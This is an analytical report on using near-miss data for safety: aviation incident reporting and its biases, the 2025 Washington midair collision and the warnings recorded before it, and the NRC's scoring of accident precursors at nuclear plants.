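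The proportions of different types of report are no more reliable than the total. The waiver gives pilots who have broken a rule a reason to report that pilots who merely found a sign confusing don't have, so altitude violations are probably over-represented. The FAA accordingly says people generally should not use ASRS data to determine distributions or trends, though it considers the data potentially very effective for identifying hazards and accident precursors. NASA cautions on *ASRS Database Online*, where anyone can search the reports, that it can't confirm their details.

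How much better reporting can raise the count depends on the reporting rate. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that people reported 91 percent of them. At that rate, better reporting could raise the count by at most 10 percent, so a rise of 40 percent would have to mean more collisions. At a rate of 10 percent, better reporting alone could multiply the count by ten. The rate for wildlife collisions is probably high partly because a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, while a misheard instruction leaves no physical evidence.

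### Estimating what nobody reported

One way to estimate a reporting rate is to compare two independent sources, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting the marked fish in a second catch. In the invented example below, an airline knows which of the events flagged by its flight recorders also led to a pilot's report.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
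|---|---|---|
| Events that happened (unknown to the airline) | 1,000 | 700 |
| Pilots' reports | 100 | 140 |
| Events flagged by recorders | 200 | 140 |
| Flagged events that a pilot also reported | 20 | 28 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 10% | 20% |
| Estimated events | 1,000 | 700 |

Pilots reported 20 of the 200 flagged events in the first year, or 10 percent. If they reported all events at that rate, the 100 reports represent 1,000 events. The same calculation gives 700 events for the second year, an improvement that the raw report counts did not show.

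The method fails if the two sources are not independent. Pilots who know the recorder flagged an event may be more likely to report it. If they reported 42 of the 140 flagged events in the second year, the estimated rate would be 30 percent and the estimated number of events would be 467, which is far too low.

In *The Impacts of Supervisor Attributes and Supervision-Related Policies on Safety*, Jablonowski and Tolle used detection-controlled estimation, which needs only one set of reports. They collected data on wells that nine of Shell's American rigs drilled over about 22 months. One equation in their model uses variables such as the number of days spent drilling to estimate how many incidents a well has. Another uses variables such as the number of different foremen to estimate whether the crew reports those incidents, since more foremen might make a cover-up harder.

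A well with no reports either had no incidents or had some that nobody reported. If λ is the expected number of incidents and r is the chance that the crew reports them, the probability of no reports is e^−λ + (1 − e^−λ)(1 − r). For a well with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the chance of no incidents is about 61 percent and the chance of no reports is about 76 percent. So about a fifth of such wells with no reports would have had an incident. The computer looks for the two equations that best fit the whole pattern of reports.

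Jablonowski and Tolle assume that nobody invents an incident and that a crew reports either all of a well's incidents or none. Their model also requires some factors that affect incidents but not reporting. They expected drilling time to be one, but if crews on long jobs grow tired of paperwork and report less, the model will count some unreported incidents as incidents that didn't happen.

The method would be harder to apply to ASRS, because an analyst would need to know which airlines and crews had filed no reports, and NASA removes that information to protect reporters. One compromise might be to estimate reporting rates inside each airline and publish only the rates.

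NASA also surveyed a sample of pilots about how many events they had experienced, in a project called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. The survey avoided the need for voluntary reports but depended on pilots' memories. A National Academies committee found that substantial fractions of the non-zero event counts were implausibly large. Many answers also looked rounded, and the committee thought that asking pilots to check their logbooks would have helped.

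Another option is to count only events that are too serious to hide. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* starts from the FAA's nine most severe runway incursions of fiscal 2024, in which planes or vehicles that should not have been on a runway came close to a collision, and calculates that there were 13 in 2025. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, at least 13 of the 22 events would fall in the second year by chance about one time in four. Events that people always report tend to be too rare to show a trend, and people often don't report the more common ones that could.

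### Whether the reports have made flying safer

There is good evidence that reports get particular defects fixed. Besides the GIPPER charts, NASA's briefing describes a taxiway area at Los Angeles airport where pilots had trouble with the markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway. In a third case, about confusing taxi instructions at Charlotte, North Carolina, the FAA replied that the airport already knew about the problem.

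NASA chose these three as examples of success, so they can't be used to estimate how often an alert leads to a repair. An independent study that checked the outcomes of a random sample of the more than 8,150 alerts NASA has issued would be inexpensive and more informative. The 640 public comments that NASA received in 2025 were overwhelmingly favourable, but they are mostly evidence that people who like the system wrote in.

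NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, the training of crews to work as a team, and the equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. It is hard to judge how much ASRS contributed. Investigators had also linked idle cockpit talk to fatal crashes in the 1970s, so the rule might well have come at about the same time without any reports.

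Reports can also accumulate without preventing an accident. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada plane landing at LaGuardia airport in New York hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the runway, and both pilots died. In *Please do something*, Ellis and Hicken (2026) found at least a dozen ASRS reports about hazards at LaGuardia from the previous two years. In one from July 2024, a copilot described being cleared to cross a runway while another plane was landing, before a controller stopped the crossing just in time. Another pilot compared LaGuardia to Washington's airport as it was before the January 2025 midair collision there.

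The July report identified the right hazard. But a dozen reports in two years is very few for one of the busiest airports in the country, and Ellis and Hicken add that similar complaints about other airports are not uncommon. The count alone was not enough to single out LaGuardia. Someone would have had to read the reports and ask why one controller could clear a crossing in front of a landing plane with nothing else to prevent it.

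A fairer test would start with warnings made before any accident. In the August 2026 bulletin, a controller describes a jet approaching Teterboro airport, near New York, on a collision course with a small plane that wasn't talking to either controller. The controller says that the published approach the jet was following lacks protection from such traffic, and that controllers had been "screaming about this for years". Researchers could collect a few hundred warnings this specific, record which ones the FAA acted on, and compare later radar data from the places it fixed with data from the places it didn't.

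Accident totals can't show whether ASRS made flying safer. Fatal airliner accidents worldwide fell from 15 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 268 to 420, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Accidents have fallen over the decades, but aircraft, engines, training and navigation all improved in the same period. The crash of flight 514 led not only to ASRS but also to an FAA requirement that airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. ASRS later helped with that equipment too, through a NASA alert about its false warnings.

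Comparing countries might help a little in judging whether these systems prevent accidents. Britain started a system similar to ASRS in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, so a researcher could check whether accident rates fell faster after each system began. But countries that set up such a system are probably improving other things as well, and most have too few airline accidents to show a clear change. NASA describes the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented as "unknowable".

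## Near-miss data before the 2025 Washington midair collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Investigators then searched ten reporting and tracking systems for earlier close calls near the airport. Their search offers a rare chance to check what near-miss data had captured before the accident and who had looked at it.

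### How the two aircraft met

The jet, which PSA Airlines was flying from Wichita for American Airlines, was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked the pilots to circle to runway 33 instead, which took them over the river's east bank. The helicopter was flying south along the same bank on Route 4, a charted route with an altitude limit of 200 feet. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet above the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a plane on a normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller farther out over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

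The controller was relying on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The Army crew twice said they had the jet in sight. But five planes were approaching from the south in the dark, and the crew did not know a collision was imminent. They had not heard the word "circling" because of poor radio reception, and somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch just as the controller told them to pass behind the jet. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no command to climb, because the system suppresses such commands below 900 feet during a descent to limit false alarms.

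The latent conditions included the position of the helicopter route and altimeter errors that the Army hadn't explained to its helicopter pilots. One controller was handling both helicopters and planes that night, although the tower had enough staff to split the job. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

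### The records from before the accident

Two FAA systems use radar data. Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) scores each encounter by how close two aircraft are, how close they will come and how fast they are converging. The Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS) reconstructs flight paths, mainly to study efficiency. Flight recorders and ground receivers also log onboard collision alarms that direct pilots to climb or descend.

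The NTSB's final report gives these counts for the area around the airport:

| Source | Period | Events | Stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month |
| ARIA: within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 210 | 5.4 a month |
| ARIA: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 a month |
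| PDARS: within 1,000 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 65.6 a month |
| PDARS: within 500 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 a month |
| Collision alarms from any aircraft within 10 nautical miles | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 | 15.3 a month |
| Airlines' collision alarms set off by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 a month |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 a year |
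| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 a year |
| Controllers' ATSAP reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 a year |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 a year |
| FAA near-midair-collision database | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 | 30 | 0.9 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The 15,214 approaches are the figure that newspapers repeated, and they need the most care. They amount to about 13 a day, or 1.6 percent of the 944,179 commercial operations in those 39 months. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and a pilot using visual separation may legally pass much closer than that. The radar count doesn't show whether anyone was using it. So the total measures how crowded the airspace was, and only a small part of it consists of what a pilot would call a near miss. The 85 closest passes are a better candidate. All of them involved arriving planes, and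 they occurred about once in 11,000 operations. (The NTSB's report prints 0.004 percent for this, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009 percent.)

The monthly PDARS rates don't match their stated period, January 2018 to February 2025, which is 86 months. Dividing 4,067 by 65.6, or 348 by 5.6, gives about 62 months. Leaving out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic cut traffic, would give exactly 62, but the report doesn't explain the difference. Averaged over all 86 months, the rates would be about 47 and 4 a month.

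The rate of 15 collision alarms a month is also less informative about helicopters than it seems. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases. Helicopters accounted for 56 of these, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators, not the Army. The airlines' own recorders logged 1.6 alarms a month involving helicopters. In more than half of those cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude.

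Of 16,116 ASAP reports connected with the airport, 85 concerned close calls with helicopters, or one in 190. The share of close calls that pilots reported depends on how a close call is defined. If it means any approach within a nautical mile and 400 feet, pilots reported about 0.4 percent of them. If it means the tightest radar category, which had about 26 events a year, the 18 annual reports would be equivalent to roughly 70 percent, although nobody has matched the reports with the radar events. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), the head of the investigation's data group, notes that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones and that no standard definition existed.

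Some individual reports described the hazard well. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his plane during an approach to runway 19 from the north. The controller had not warned him, and he suggested better separation from helicopters flying along the river.

An event in 2013 resembled the accident even more closely. FlightGlobal's *E170's near-collision with UH-1N foreshadowed fatal Washington accident* (2026) describes how the crew of a Republic Airlines jet accepted a change from runway 1 to runway 33 and met a military helicopter on Route 4. The helicopter crew said they had the jet in sight, and the controller told them to pass behind it. The two aircraft came within 0.18 nautical miles, or about 1,100 feet, at the same height before the jet's captain turned hard right. It was daylight, and the jet's crew had also seen the helicopter.

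### Why the records led to little change

Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA sent reviewers 874 automatic reports about the area around the airport, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The FAA's definition covers any incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet, and any event that a pilot reports as a collision hazard. At the PDARS rate of 5.6 encounters a month, aircraft would have come within 500 feet of each other about 200 times in those three years.

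In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress that reproduces the report's analysis, NTSB chairwoman Homendy explains that reviewers mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule, and judged the risk subjectively. A close pass under visual separation usually breaks no rule. The reviewers also didn't normally look for voluntary reports of the same event, so a pilot's account of a frightening pass and the radar track of it could be held in different offices.

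Nobody routinely looked at the events together, although ARIA had a display for doing so and PDARS could have mapped the encounters at any time. In 2022 the FAA introduced a procedure for finding patterns across events, but suspended it after three months for revision and still had no date for using it nationwide when the NTSB finished its report.

The aircraft's operators knew even less. PSA received data on collision alarms through the ASIAS programme, three to six months late, but had no access to the radar counts. Its pilots were required to report only alarms with an instruction to climb or descend, which the equipment suppresses near the ground. The milder "traffic" alerts continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport didn't record them in their monitoring data.

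The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. Helicopter crews often couldn't tell that they had set off an alarm in another aircraft, because an aircraft without the equipment receives no alert. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after investigators told it about its part in such events. That is only one case, but it suggests that some of the inaction was due to a lack of information.

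A former quality specialist who worked in the control tower from 2018 to early 2022 told investigators that losses of separation were common and went largely unreported. She said that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising problems. The tower's operations manager, however, described its safety culture as "robust", and controllers said they were comfortable using ATSAP. The specialist's account is one person's, but other staff also feared retaliation, and some would talk to investigators only when they had retired or were about to. Army pilots said they felt free to raise concerns, yet pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident.

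The 2013 near miss led some controllers to form a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. This didn't happen, and members recalled no explanation from higher levels of the FAA. The group then asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots where conflicts were likely. The FAA refused because its rules use that term for movements on the ground. An inspector who spent nine months at the tower also warned its manager about the danger of the helicopter routes.

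### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster. It refers to a gradual shift away from a standard, in which each departure that causes no harm makes the next seem more acceptable. People usually depart from the standard for ordinary reasons, such as keeping traffic moving.

Under the standard at Washington, a pilot had to identify the other aircraft before asking for visual separation. An Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. The instructor on the accident flight replied so quickly that the NTSB thinks he had probably formed the same habit. Controllers assumed that pilots who reported traffic "in sight" could see it. The tower's operations manager described the working attitude there as "make it work" and said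 that it pushed the limits of the rules.

Conflict alerts had also become routine. In the half hour before the collision, an alert can be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions, although several of these came from the same alert. In research cited by the NTSB, 81 to 87 percent of such alerts were nuisance alerts. A controller who hears mostly false alarms can reasonably ignore one for a few seconds, but that delay is dangerous when the alert is real.

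In the PDARS data, 260 of the 523 helicopters that used the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025 exceeded its altitude limit at least once. This is the best available measure of departure from a standard, but it only partly fits Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. Some pilots probably believed they were at 200 feet because their altimeters were wrong, and the Army had never measured the deviations. The count also covers only 13 months, so it shows that flying too high was common but not whether it had become more common.

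The absence of collisions was weak evidence of safety. If each of the 15,214 approaches had carried a collision risk of 1 in 5,000, the chance of seeing no collision would still have been about 5 percent. At 390 approaches a month, that risk would produce nearly one collision a year. So 39 months without a collision could not, by themselves, rule out a risk that no airline would accept. But a controller who had handled thousands of these approaches without trouble would have felt that they proved visual separation worked.

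"Normalization of deviance" is an easy diagnosis after a disaster. Other busy towers presumably take shortcuts too, and people call them efficiency as long as nothing goes wrong. The NTSB didn't measure how often pilots at other airports claim to see traffic they haven't found. Without that comparison, the idea is more useful for explaining how people at Washington came to accept the danger than for identifying which airport was the most dangerous.

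### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Six weeks after the collision, Homendy told reporters, "There clearly were indicators, where safety trending could occur" (FlightGlobal). The final report concludes that the FAA had multiple opportunities to identify the risk, and FAA officials conceded at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the indicators. But investigators reached these conclusions by searching one airport's records after an accident there. A fairer test is whether the same records, read in 2024, would have distinguished Washington from other airports.

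The one measure for which the NTSB gives a national comparison would not have singled out Washington. From February 2020 to February 2025, Washington had 13.9 collision alarms per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. If the ranking starts from the highest rate, a threshold low enough to flag Washington would also have flagged 113 other airports. Assuming none of those had an airliner collision in the same years, all 113 were false positives. A random selection of 114 airports would have included Washington 44 percent of the time, so the measure was essentially no better than chance at identifying it.

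The alarm rate fails here because it can't register anything once a descending plane is below 900 feet, which is where the helicopters were. The ASIAS programme had noticed a cluster of alarms near two bridges north and south of the airport, where planes were still high enough to trigger them. Texas City's level gauge had the same kind of gap, since it covered only the bottom few feet of a tower.

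Radar counts of close encounters don't have this gap, and the FAA had them. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of Washington's count with those of other airports using the same definition. In April 2025 the FAA released an analysis of airports with charted helicopter routes, using PDARS data, collision alarms and near-miss reports. It left out Washington, which was to be reviewed separately. So it's impossible to say whether Washington's 85 very close passes in 39 months were exceptional.

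If the FAA had decided in 2022 to investigate any airport with more than one such pass a month, Washington, with 2.2, would have qualified. The number of other airports that would have qualified is unknown, but it matters less because each investigation could have taken little work. Somebody would have compared the helicopter chart with the approach paths and noticed the 75-foot gap. FAA rules already required an annual review of every helicopter route chart, regardless of how many such passes occurred, but the agency couldn't document any such reviews for the Washington area.

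The FAA's audit after the accident gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a chart review would raise. The agency finished auditing all of its helicopter charts in November 2025 and gave priority to updates in eleven areas, including Los Angeles, New York, Chicago, the Grand Canyon and Baltimore–Washington. Some of those changes may be minor, and the audit used the lessons of the crash. Still, eleven areas is a manageable number, and a chart review would have been well worth doing even if it had raised ten false alarms for each real problem.

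Someone could also have made a crude forecast from the radar counts. Aircraft of these sizes collide if their centres pass within roughly 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. If the 85 closest passes had been spread evenly over separations of up to 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, the expected number of collisions would be 85 × (65 ÷ 1,500) × (20 ÷ 200), or about 0.37 in 39 months, which is one collision in about nine years.

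The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Using the 210 passes within 600 and 400 feet gives about 1.1 collisions in the same 39 months, when there were none. The passes weren't evenly spread, because many planes flew almost directly over a helicopter with a few hundred feet to spare, and pilots who saw each other would have steered away. The true figure could easily have been ten times lower than the first estimate, or one collision in ninety years. Even that should have been alarming for one type of encounter at one airport, and a rough estimate like this would have been harder to dismiss than a list of separate events.

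The organisations that did review the reports were not alarmed. The controllers' union helped review pilots' and controllers' reports and found no increased risk of a midair collision at Washington. The pilots' union knew of none either. PSA considered the airport one of its most complex, but mainly because of errors on the ground. Helicopter close calls made up one in 190 pilot reports, so even a careful reader would probably have missed the problem in a count of reports.

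The best argument that the accident could have been foreseen therefore rests on the tower's working group and the chart. Controllers identified the route and the approach involved years in advance, and they based their concern on the geometry of the two paths, not on a trend in near misses. Nobody has counted the proposals from controllers at other airports that the FAA rejected without a disaster following, but a route that allowed 75 feet between a helicopter and an airliner was defective regardless of that number. The date of the accident was unpredictable because helicopters and airliners rarely met there. Runway 33 handled only about 7 percent of landings when planes arrived from the south, and a little over one helicopter a day used that part of the route, so years could pass without such a meeting.

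### Responses since the accident

The FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport. In March 2025 it removed from the charts the part of Route 4 that runs past the airport. The NTSB said this went further than its urgent recommendation. The FAA later removed the rest of the route. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), citing the aviation outlet AeroTime, reports that the FAA cut arrivals from 36 to 26 an hour, then raised the limit to 30 in January 2026.

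In May 2026 the FAA said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and planes near congested airports. Controllers must now keep them apart by a set distance on radar or by altitude. A pass that used to be legal is now a violation, so reviewers who check only for broken rules should catch it. Recorded violations may therefore rise even as flying becomes safer.

The Army has changed its near-miss database so that every report goes to the safety officer of the pilot's unit, who has to respond. That could help if pilots begin to file reports. The NTSB also asked the Army to ask pilots why they don't use the reporting system, and to start analysing flight data from its helicopters, which would have revealed the altitude problem without anyone filing a report. A 2024 Army directive calls for a full safety management system, but units have until the end of 2030 to comply.

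Two of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA deal directly with near-miss data. One is to notify everyone involved soon after a near collision or a collision alarm, while the records still exist. The other is to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of all such encounters and their locations. Airlines, helicopter units and outside researchers could use the database to make the comparison between airports that is still missing. Changes in the reporting rate would affect it less than they affect any of the voluntary systems. A poor definition could still make it misleading, since a count dominated by harmless passes a mile apart would mostly rank airports by helicopter traffic.

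Progress has been slow. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA crash* reports that Homendy told senators in February 2026, after the final report, that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not produced a simple definition of a close call. In September, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including its response on equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, according to Ryan's AVweb article *NTSB* (2026). The public database does not appear to have opened by November 2026.

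Close encounters have continued. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) describes one in August that involved the president's helicopter. In November, a National Academies committee reviewing the accident at Congress's request concluded that the FAA and the Army had not done enough before the collision to identify and address recurring collision risks, and that some of the weaknesses persist, according to UA.News. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the committee called for stronger safety oversight and a comprehensive assessment of the airport's capacity.

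## Accident precursors at US nuclear plants

Before the Washington collision, the FAA had records of thousands of close passes but no agreed way to judge how dangerous each one was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has worked on the same problem since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the chance that a mishap or fault at a nuclear plant would have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. A precursor is an event or degraded state that forms part of a known path to an accident.

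In 1978, a committee that had reviewed an early study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with the methods the study had used to predict accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and an official inquiry called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry. The programme grew out of both recommendations, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts also went back and scored events from 1969 onwards.

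### How analysts score an event

Plants must by law report certain events to the NRC. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory discard about 85 percent of the reports, because they don't involve anything like a loss of outside electricity or a failed emergency pump. Analysts study the rest with a computer model of the particular plant. The model contains chains of events that start with something like a burst pipe and end in either a safe shutdown or core damage, and it gives each barrier along the way a chance of failing. The analysts then:

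1. establish what happened and which equipment was broken or under repair at the time;
2. enter those facts in the model as certainties, so that a pump that failed has a failure chance of 1;
3. leave the other barriers at their usual chances of failure;
4. add up the chances of all the remaining paths to core damage.

If the event upset the reactor, the result is the chance of core damage given that event. If someone only found a broken part, the result is the extra chance of core damage while it was broken.

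An event or fault that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor. At 1 in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. Some plants have a higher threshold for events that upset the reactor, though not for broken parts, so that routine shutdowns don't count. In 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million but was not a precursor, because the threshold for such events there is 18 in a million.

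### Two barriers and a battery

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam has a 1 in 100 chance. Either can keep the core cool, so the fuel overheats only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1/50 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000, and the event is an important precursor even though nothing overheated.

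Now suppose the generator and the pump both need the same battery to start, and the battery is flat one time in 1,000. A flat battery disables both, so the chance of core damage is 1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/5,000), or about 1 in 830. This is six times the earlier 1 in 5,000, and it makes the storm a significant precursor. The battery accounts for five-sixths of the danger, even though it is by far the most reliable of the three. Testing the pump by itself would hardly reveal this, since the battery raises the pump's failure rate only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

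Real plants have had shared weaknesses like this. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads from the water-treatment system clogged the strainers of all the backup feedwater pumps. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, the same mechanical fault twice in three days jammed both breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically, and operators shut it down by hand.

If there had been no storm, and a routine test had found the dead generator after three months, the analysts would have had to include the chance of a storm. If storms cut the power once in 20 years, the chance in three months is about 1 in 80. The score is then 1/80 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 400,000, minus the small risk the plant would have had with a working generator. If the test had found the fault after one month, the score would have been less than 1 in a million, too low for the fault to count as a precursor. The score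 of a latent condition therefore rises with the time it goes unnoticed.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001 the NRC asked plants about cracks that run around the nozzles in the lid of a reactor vessel, because such a crack could let the pressure blow a nozzle out. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, agreed to check all 69 nozzles. In early 2002 workers found three that leaked. While repairing one, they discovered a cavity in the lid beside it, about 6.6 inches long and up to 5 inches wide.

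The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which had leaked through the cracked nozzle and corroded the steel. This steel is normally 165 millimetres (6.5 inches) thick, according to *Nuclear Engineering International*. Only the stainless-steel lining, about 0.3 inches thick, was left to hold in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The plant's owner concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years, according to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005).

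There had been plenty of signs. In March 1990, access holes were requested so that staff could clean and inspect the lid, which had boric acid on it that could damage the steel. The plant put off making them. Staff saw deposits again in 1998 and blamed a leaking flange, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. They also blamed the flange when a radiation monitor's filters, which normally lasted a month, began to clog much faster. A company spokesman said that some of the leakage probably did come from the flange. Such signs are hard to use because a harmless explanation can be partly true.

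In *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, the owner's report to the NRC, Bergendahl (2002) acknowledges that plant staff knew the nozzles might crack but had not expected serious damage to the lid.

Later in 2002, plant staff found two more latent conditions. After a large leak, cooling water collects in a sump, and pumps send it back through the core. Loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump, which supplied both of the plant's independent cooling systems. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Both weaknesses had existed since the reactor started up in 1977.

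The analysts scored the three faults together at 0.006 over one year. Most of this comes from one path. They estimated a 0.03 chance of a large leak that year (normally 0.000005), a 0.2 chance that the sump would then clog, and a 0.8 chance that operators could not keep the cooling going if it did, which multiply to 0.0048. With the model's usual figure for the sump, 0.00005, the same path would have scored 1.5 in a million. The dirty sump had been fairly unimportant for 25 years because a large leak was so unlikely, but it became dangerous as the lid corroded.

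The NRC's ordinary inspection process rates each fault separately. It placed the lid above 1 in 10,000, the sump between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the pumps lower still. The precursor programme's main advantage here is that it scores the faults together, which a count of overdue repairs can't do.

The figure of 6 in 1,000 is rough because it depends on experts' opinions about how fast the cavity could have grown. It also ranged from several in 1,000 to several in 100 under different assumptions about the sump. The owner's analysis found that the lid would not have been expected to fail in the condition workers found it in. This doesn't contradict the score, because the NRC's analysts treated the size of the cavity as uncertain and considered how bad it could have been. They did not factor in that the lid held, since factoring in such outcomes would give every near miss a score of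 zero.

### Recent counts

In 2024 the plants filed 165 event reports, and 24 of them passed the first screening. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted ten precursors for the year. Three were at the South Texas plant, which had previously had only one. Another was a generator failure for which the plant had filed no event report, so reporting is incomplete even where the law requires it. The NRC has since published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

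From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. An annual report from about 2018 counted 149 in the preceding decade. Some reactors closed in the meantime, but far fewer than half. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC also found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for reporting to Congress in fiscal 2025.

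The number of precursors shows no statistically significant trend over the last decade. Hunter takes this as a sign that the plants' safety programmes and the NRC's oversight are working. This is weak evidence, because with an average of about seven events a year, anything but a large change would probably go undetected. Precursors caused by emergency generator failures did become more common, with 16 in three years, equal to the previous record.

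The number of precursors is also a poor measure of total risk, because two of the 74, both losses of outside electricity, account for about 65 percent of that risk.

### What the scores can and can't do

A probability makes it possible to compare events that have nothing else in common. These are some of the NRC's significant precursors:

| Year | Plant | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
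| 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire in electrical cables | 4 in 10 |
| 1978 | Rancho Seco | Faulty instruments delayed operators from sending in cooling water | 3 in 10 |
| 1975 | Kewaunee | Resin beads clogged the strainers of the backup pumps | 3 in 100 |
| 1981 | Brunswick 1 | Oyster shells built up in a heat exchanger, which failed while the spare was under repair | 7 in 1,000 |
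| 2002 | Davis-Besse | Acid corroded the lid, and debris threatened the sump and pumps | 6 in 1,000 |
| 1977 | Davis-Besse | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |

In a simple count, each of these would be one event. Judging by the scores, the candle incident was about 60 times as dangerous as the oyster shell incident. The exact ratio isn't reliable, but few people would dispute that the candle incident was more dangerous.

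The method needs a detailed model of how a plant can fail, and it can score only the failure paths in that model. Nobody has such a model for AI systems. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, although a fire has the highest score in the table. Analysts have to judge those risks separately, often without a full calculation. The agency finished adding earthquakes to all the models only in 2017 and added high winds in 2020.

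The problem was harder at Davis-Besse. In 2001 the industry worried mainly that a nozzle might blow out, and few people had considered that a lengthwise crack could let acid eat through the lid. The analysts later raised their estimate of the chance of a large leak 6,000-fold, but only because workers had found the hole. The cavity was probably already large in 2001, yet it was not counted among that year's precursors.

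The calculation also omits some faults. Plants don't usually have to report the failure of one of several duplicate pumps, so an analyst may never learn that it overlapped with another fault. Analysts search at most a year of earlier reports for overlaps, and they don't redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals one. Inspectors' reports fill some of these gaps.

The long-run decline in precursors since 1969 is probably real, but changes in method make its size uncertain. Before the 1990s, analysts usually excluded the failure of a single safety component if a duplicate still worked, so the early counts are too low and the true decline is larger than it looks. But they also used simpler calculations until 1992, which may have given some early events too high a score.

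### Scores and actual core damage

The NRC says one of the programme's original aims was to provide a "partial check" on the accident paths that risk studies predict. Adding up the scores gives a crude check on them, since the total should be close to the number of accidents. The NRC's list of significant precursors has 57 entries between 1969 and 2002, and their scores add up to about 1.06. American commercial reactors had one core-damage accident in those years, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list because the core was actually damaged.

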